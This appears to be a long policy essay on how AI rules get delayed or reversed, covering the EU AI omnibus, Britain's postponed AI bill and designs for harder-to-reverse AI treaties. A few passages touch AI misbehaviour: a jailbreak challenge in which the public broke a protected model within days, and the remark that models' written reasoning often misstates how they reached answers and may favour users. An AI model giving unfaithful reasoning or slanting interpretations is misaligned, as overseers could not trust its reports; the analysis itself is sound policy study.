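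The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. The largest group of duties it postponed, those for "high-risk" AI, would have applied six days later. They include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
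| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including tests of the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. A company that sells the first unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. This gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline, as nine campaign groups led by European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned in *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

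The omnibus also permanently weakened some duties. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Developers who decide that their system is not high-risk, even though it serves a purpose classed as high-risk, must still enter it in a public database, but no longer have to publish their reasons. The omnibus removes AI in machinery from the Act's main regime, and the European Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

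Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU also spelled out the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to inspect companies and impose daily penalties. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risks.

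The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have faced unnecessary costs. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, made the same case, calling the delay urgent and warning that the standards would not be finished in time. EDRi replied that the EU should have sped up the guidance and given regulators more resources. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also mentioned diplomatic pressure. All these explanations could be partly right, because the standards were late and companies had lobbied for more than extra time.

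Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the omnibus in November 2025, so this was not simply a successor undoing a rival's law. The Parliament had changed more, since the 2024 election moved it to the right. The rules were also easy to attack because they had not yet applied. Few companies had finished paying for compliance, and nobody had yet used the new protections, so nobody could say from experience what losing them would mean.

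### Did the treaty stand in the way?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that it did. The omnibus's 47 introductory paragraphs, which explain the EU's reasons, don't mention the convention. EDRi's long critique doesn't either, although it accuses the EU of weakening fundamental rights before the rules protecting them had applied. The campaigners based their arguments on the Act itself and the EU's own procedures, and these arguments helped defeat the Commission's plan to drop the database entries altogether.

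In March 2026 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, warned that "simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards". The Council of Europe's announcement of his report included a call for consistent enforcement of three EU laws, including the AI Act, but did not mention the organisation's own convention.

The critics had little to gain from citing the convention, because it was not in force and the EU had only the interim duty not to defeat its purpose. Supporters of ratification had also stressed how little the treaty would demand. According to Electron Libre's *Council of Europe AI Convention*, two parliamentary committees recommended joining because they considered the convention compatible with the AI Act and no threat to existing EU rules. European Interest likewise described the treaty as a global baseline and the Act as a higher standard. The treaty's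 low demands made ratification easy, but they also meant that the EU could cut a good deal from the Act without falling below the treaty's minimum.

A more ambitious critic could have pointed out that the EU had promised to apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, then left many high-risk systems without the Act's main safeguards for another 16 months. If the convention had been in force, another party might have asked what measures the EU was applying to those systems in the meantime. The EU could reasonably have answered that its data protection and anti-discrimination laws already applied, and that it had mentioned in its declaration that other EU laws might contribute.

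### Britain waits for an international agreement

Britain has postponed a promised AI law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year. By February 2025 ministers had delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. By June they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant at least another year's delay.

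Andy Burnham gave a different reason to wait when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that common international principles should come before a national AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes G20 members will agree on his Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. Parliament's human rights committee had called in September for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied by emphasising the work of existing regulators and has set no timetable for a bill.

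Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe convention, which is too loose on private companies to require Labour's promised bill anyway.

The case for starting with an international agreement is reasonable. Common rules would reduce the risk that developers move elsewhere, and a British law passed first might not fit what other countries later accept. But waiting for an agreement gives countries that dislike regulation some control over when Britain legislates. The next British election is due by August 2029, so even if the G20 agrees on schedule, Labour would have less than two years to pass a law before voters could replace it. If the talks fail, Labour will have been in office for more than three years without passing an AI law.

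### Missing coverage

| Case | What happened | Closest international commitment | Did it require the rule? | Did defenders cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty for developers | Revoked, January 2025 | AI convention, signed but not ratified | No | No sign of it |
| US guidance for agencies | Replaced, April 2025 | AI convention, signed but not ratified | No | No sign of it |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed and redirected, June 2025 | Seoul Declaration, non-binding | No | No sign of it |
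| US chip export framework | Not enforced from May 2025 | Wassenaar Arrangement, non-binding | No | No; some allies opposed the rule |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed by 12 to 16 months, July 2026 | AI convention, ratified but not in force | No | No; critics relied on EU law |
| British AI bill | Postponed since 2024 | AI convention, signed but not ratified | No | No sign of it |

No international obligation was binding, in force and specific enough to require any of these rules. No government in the table therefore had to choose between breaking such an obligation and keeping a rule it disliked, so the cases do not show that binding obligations fail.

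Agreements with better coverage might not have been possible, though. Some of the governments that negotiated the agreements wanted room to change their AI rules, and may have accepted the terms only because they were so loose. A strict treaty might have had fewer members, and might not have included the countries whose rules later changed.

The EU offers the closest thing to a test, because the AI Act binds each national government. Germany pressed hard for looser rules on industrial AI. It could not exempt its manufacturers with a German law, so it had to persuade the other member states and the European Parliament. The resulting change took machinery out of the Act's main regime but left toys, medical devices and other products in it, and EDRi describes it as narrower than the most extreme proposals. We can't know how far Germany would have gone alone, but it seems to have got less than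 it wanted. Because the obligation was precise and enforceable in court, Germany had to bargain for a change it might otherwise have made by itself.

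## Designing an AI agreement that is harder to reverse, and the price of doing so

No AI agreement constrains the United States or China as firmly as the AI Act constrains Germany. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, and these differ greatly in how easily a later government could withdraw.

### How members would leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and asks when they should raise the cap. Finke looks for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties includes a condition for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for states that want to leave earlier.

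The agreement Finke recommends would run for five years. During that time its members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The members would have to accept these conditions, which would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

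Finke chose a four-month notice period so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a country that never joined. Such a country might get enough chips to train a model at the cap and start building a data centre for them, but the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared.

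A four-month notice period would do very little to restrain a hostile new government. A president who gave notice on 20 January would be free of the agreement on 20 May, with three years and eight months of the term left.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty has no end date, and a member could leave only if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently under the other members' supervision. Even then, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if they had credible evidence that the departing country was building superintelligence.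 *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same exit terms.

These terms make lawful withdrawal almost useless to a government that wants to build more powerful AI, but that government could still openly break the agreement. An American president who had decided to leave would probably keep the country's chips and wait to see what the other parties did, rather than let Chinese officials watch engineers disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

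*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty. Developers could train models using more than a set amount of computing power if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause projects with unacceptable risks. A government hostile to the treaty could most easily get around it by weakening its own institute, for example by appointing a director who never ordered a pause. This would be less effective if foreign institutes could also pause American projects, but Congress would be much less likely to accept that.

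A treaty could deal with outside rivals and hostile successors separately. Members could suspend the cap within weeks if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large enough data centre, but would otherwise have to give several years' notice to withdraw. This is compatible with Finke's reasoning, which would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The long notice would make withdrawal less attractive, though a government could still breach the treaty or weaken its rules in practice while it waited.

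### What happens when the term runs out

A five-year agreement would always outlast the American presidential term in which it began, so at least one election would come before the decision on renewal. Whether the agreement was renewed could depend heavily on its expiry date. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021 unless both countries extended it. Trump's government had not agreed terms with Russia when he left office on 20 January. Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years with two days to spare. If the treaty had been due to expire three weeks earlier, it would probably have lapsed.

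The renewal rule matters more than the length of the term. If every member must agree to continue, a hostile government can end the agreement by doing nothing. Finke's proposal seems to have this weakness, because the agreement would end after five years unless the members agreed on something else. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase, which would help if the hostile government wasn't in that group.

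The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a stronger rule, which let a majority of its members extend it for everyone after its first 25 years. It took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. No single government could have ended the treaty by refusing to renew it, although any could still have withdrawn. An AI agreement with this rule would prevent one government from rolling back safety rules by letting the agreement expire, but a government that wanted a real chance to reconsider after five years might not sign it.

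### Tests for relaxing a limit

Members could instead agree in advance on the conditions for raising the cap. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. The condition should also leave governments enough sovereignty that they don't feel driven to break the agreement. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether anyone has met it, and it should preferably have worked in earlier treaties.

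| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no incidents for a period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

This kind of condition stops a new government from lawfully raising the cap just by declaring that AI is safe. But every condition in the table gives somebody a way to manipulate the result. Developers who expect a cap to end on a fixed date can stockpile chips for that day. Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A state whose participation in the joint project is essential could block any relaxation by staying out.

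Progress in safety gets the best rating for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its test, its members would have relaxed the cap too early.

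A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole and would be harder to fool with a single result. But a hostile government would try to influence who sat on it. Governments might also disagree with the council, for example about how much weight to give mass unemployment compared with loss of control over AI.

### Penalties that nobody has to vote for

Other governments often decide not to punish a breach because they want something else from the offender. Negotiators can reduce this problem by making the penalty apply unless governments act to stop it.

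In 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia couldn't use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. However, Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the sanctions have little force in those two countries.

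Someone also has to start the penalty process. Since 2011, when the European Commission recommends fining a euro country that has an excessive budget deficit, the fine takes effect unless a large majority of member governments rejects it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced such fines, but the Commission recommended cancelling them.

The Montreal Protocol penalizes non-members. Its members must ban trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* proposes a similar rule, under which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. This would hurt the United States much less than a country that imports its chips, although American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

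Negotiators would need to combine several of these measures. In the illustrative model, a guaranteed penalty of 15 would make open breach a losing choice, but the new government could still gain 7.4 by hollowing out the rule. The treaty could also require three years' notice and give foreign inspectors a 60 percent chance of catching a government that hollowed out the rule, which would then face the same penalty of 15.

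| Route | Gain over four years | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Withdrawal with three years' notice | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Hollowing out | 8.4 | 1 + 0.6 × 15 = 10 | −1.6 |

The rule now survives intact. A successor would have to gain more than about 3.6 a year from being rid of it for any route to be worthwhile, ten times as much as in the original example. But a government deciding whether to join would know that it could face the same penalties.

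### Chips that need several governments' consent

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to build part of an agreement into the hardware. Each AI chip would contain a security processor that enforced rules about what the chip could run. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all, or a large majority, of the participating states had digitally signed them. A new American president couldn't switch the rules off by decree, because an American signature alone wouldn't be enough.

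Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a newer version would lock itself, so that everyone used the latest rules. Any state could then threaten to make everyone's chips stop working by refusing to sign an update. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller group of states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

A later government could still remove this protection, but doing so would take time. If its country made its own chips, it could start producing ordinary ones. Aarne and Petrie expect the delay to give other states time to react, though it might not be much. If a country's total computing power normally doubled every year, and a new government switched all production to ordinary chips on its first day, half of the country's computing power would be unrestricted after about a year. The government would then have three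 years of a four-year term left to use it. For now, no country can make the most advanced chips entirely at home, so foreign suppliers could refuse to help.

A government could also order its engineers to break the chips' protections, or veto stricter rules. If every state has to sign, the state least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can become.

Many countries would dislike giving foreign governments a say over their data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some basic uses, whatever the states later decided. They also discuss a "ratchet" that would let the rules be loosened but never tightened, which would reassure users who feared abuse. But the ratchet would also help a later government hostile to the rules, because any relaxation it obtained would be permanent.

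### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build their agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant clauses, consider how a lawyer might interpret them and estimate the chance of a breach. If the chance was too high, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

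This might help against hollowing out. A minister who wants to mislead a treaty's inspectors needs staff to prepare the false reports, and agents that did this work could refuse. But an agent's refusal can't make the government do what the treaty requires. The agent couldn't hire new AI inspectors if a minister decided not to replace those who left, or stop a parliament from repealing a testing law. Once the country had lawfully left the treaty, the agent might have no duty left to enforce.

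A later government could also retrain or replace the agents, or give the work to people. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises that a state might pass forbidden tasks to agents in another department, and that other countries would need to check that the agents still followed the agreed text. The written reasoning of current models often doesn't match how they reached an answer, and they may favour an interpretation that suits their user. In a leading international law competition for students in 2025, AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. Foreign inspectors would need regular access to the agents, and a government planning to replace the agents would have good reason to refuse it.

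### May one majority bind the next?

Voters who elect a party that promised to repeal an AI law can reasonably expect it to do so. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on a similar principle in 2015, when it upheld a tax law that overrode a treaty with Turkey. It said that democratic power lasts for a limited time, so later legislatures must be able to correct earlier ones. Thomas Jefferson went further in 1789, arguing that laws should expire after 19 years because one generation had no right to bind another.

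Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik defended international constraints in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009). They argued that constitutional democracy has never meant simply doing what the current majority wants. In their view, international institutions can strengthen democracy by limiting the influence of special interests, protecting minorities and individual rights, and improving public debate.

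The argument that international commitments can limit the influence of special interests fits AI testing quite well, because developers have much more reason to lobby against the tests than most voters have to defend them. A treaty could stop a government from quietly weakening the tests to help developers. But Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied in 2011 that special interests can influence international bodies too. Large AI companies would certainly try, and they could afford to send experts to every meeting.

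The defence is also much weaker when a party campaigns openly on repeal and wins. In that case, it supports rules that make the government act in public and give opponents time to respond, such as a required vote or a notice period. It gives less support to penalties so heavy that no elected government could realistically change the law.

The argument for strong constraints is better when the danger crosses borders. People in Kenya or Brazil can't vote in American elections, but a disaster caused by an American AI model could kill them. A treaty gives their governments some say over that risk. This argument justifies locking in rules against catastrophic harm, but not every AI rule a government likes, such as its preferred way of labelling AI-generated pictures.

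### A limit that was right five years ago

An AI treaty could also lock in a mistake. Researchers still disagree about where to set a limit. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Even a well-chosen cap on training operations would go out of date quickly. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, or 243 (3⁵) over five years. If the trend continued, a developer who stayed within a cap of 10²⁴ operations could by then train a model as capable as one that needs about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. A government that wanted weaker limits could get them by blocking every update to the cap. Scher and colleagues would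 restrict research into better training methods, partly to prevent this.

The limit could also become too strict. New safety methods might make larger models safe, and a fixed limit would then needlessly delay useful medicines and other benefits. Supporters of strong limits reply that a limit that is too loose is worse, because a country can recover from a few years' delay but perhaps not from losing control of a dangerous system.

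A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let r be the chance that the rule is still right when a successor wants to repeal it, L the harm from repealing a good rule, and C the harm from keeping a bad one. Holding the rule in place is worthwhile if

r × L > (1 − r) × C.

If L is 100 times C, the condition holds even when r is only about 1 percent. L therefore has to measure only the harm that the particular rule would prevent. Otherwise, the condition would justify locking in almost any precaution, including useless ones. For a training cap set years earlier, the amount of harm it would prevent may be unknown.

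### A treaty that governments will join

A treaty with heavy penalties and no exit would protect very little if the United States and China refused to sign it. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a similar problem in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments can't predict how strongly voters and companies at home will press them to restrict imports. An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend its promise if it accepts a penalty. This makes agreements easier to reach and more likely to last, because a government under pressure can use the clause instead of leaving for good. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage routine use, but low enough that governments prefer accepting it to breaking the agreement. Fixed terms, as in the coffee agreements that Koremenos described, can also make states more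 willing to sign.

Some treaties without an exit clause have attracted many members. More than 170 states belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which North Korea tried and failed to leave. But the covenant's committee can't issue binding judgments. Governments seem more willing to accept a treaty they can't leave when it has little power to make them comply. It would be much harder to persuade them to join an AI treaty with inspections, automatic penalties and no exit clause.

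An escape clause in an AI treaty might let a government suspend a testing duty for up to one year in any four, if it announced the suspension and let inspectors keep working. A later government that opposed the duty would probably suspend it for the whole year, but the duty would still apply for the other three, and the testing laboratories might survive the gap. For a cap on the most powerful models, though, one year without limits could be enough to build the system the treaty was meant to prevent. An escape clause therefore suits reporting and routine testing better than an absolute limit.

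### Fixed duties and adjustable limits

Many proposals try to keep a treaty durable and up to date by fixing the duties and procedures in its text while letting someone adjust the numbers. The protection then depends on who can adjust them. Scholefield and colleagues note that Biden's executive order let the commerce secretary revise the reporting threshold. Trump could have left the order in place and had his own commerce secretary raise the threshold until no company had to report.

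An international body is harder for one government to control. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, if they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it, and members have used this power repeatedly. The International Whaling Commission has a weaker rule. A member can escape a new limit by objecting in time, and Norway still hunts whales commercially because it objected to the 1982 ban.

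*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would let the head of its agency change the computing threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. An American government hostile to the treaty would have one vote, so it could not raise the threshold or block a reduction on its own. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a technical body adjusts the details, but a council that starts with only the United States and China can veto its changes. The two powers would probably find this version easier to accept.

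A hostile government could also weaken the body's inspections, without changing any threshold, by refusing to pay its share of the budget. The United States normally pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would base its members' contributions on the UN scale. Members could require payment in advance or build up a reserve, but the body would still be damaged if a large country refused to pay for several years.

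Negotiators could avoid some of the voting problems by agreeing on future changes at the start, as the Kigali Amendment did with its falling limits on refrigerant gases. The computing cap might fall by a set proportion each year unless both the United States and China agreed to stop it. A new president who disliked the cap would then need China's consent to prevent the next cut. But negotiators can't know how fast training methods will improve, so they would also need a way to correct the schedule. If either country could veto a correction, a president hostile to the cap could keep the limits weak by blocking changes to a schedule that fell too slowly.
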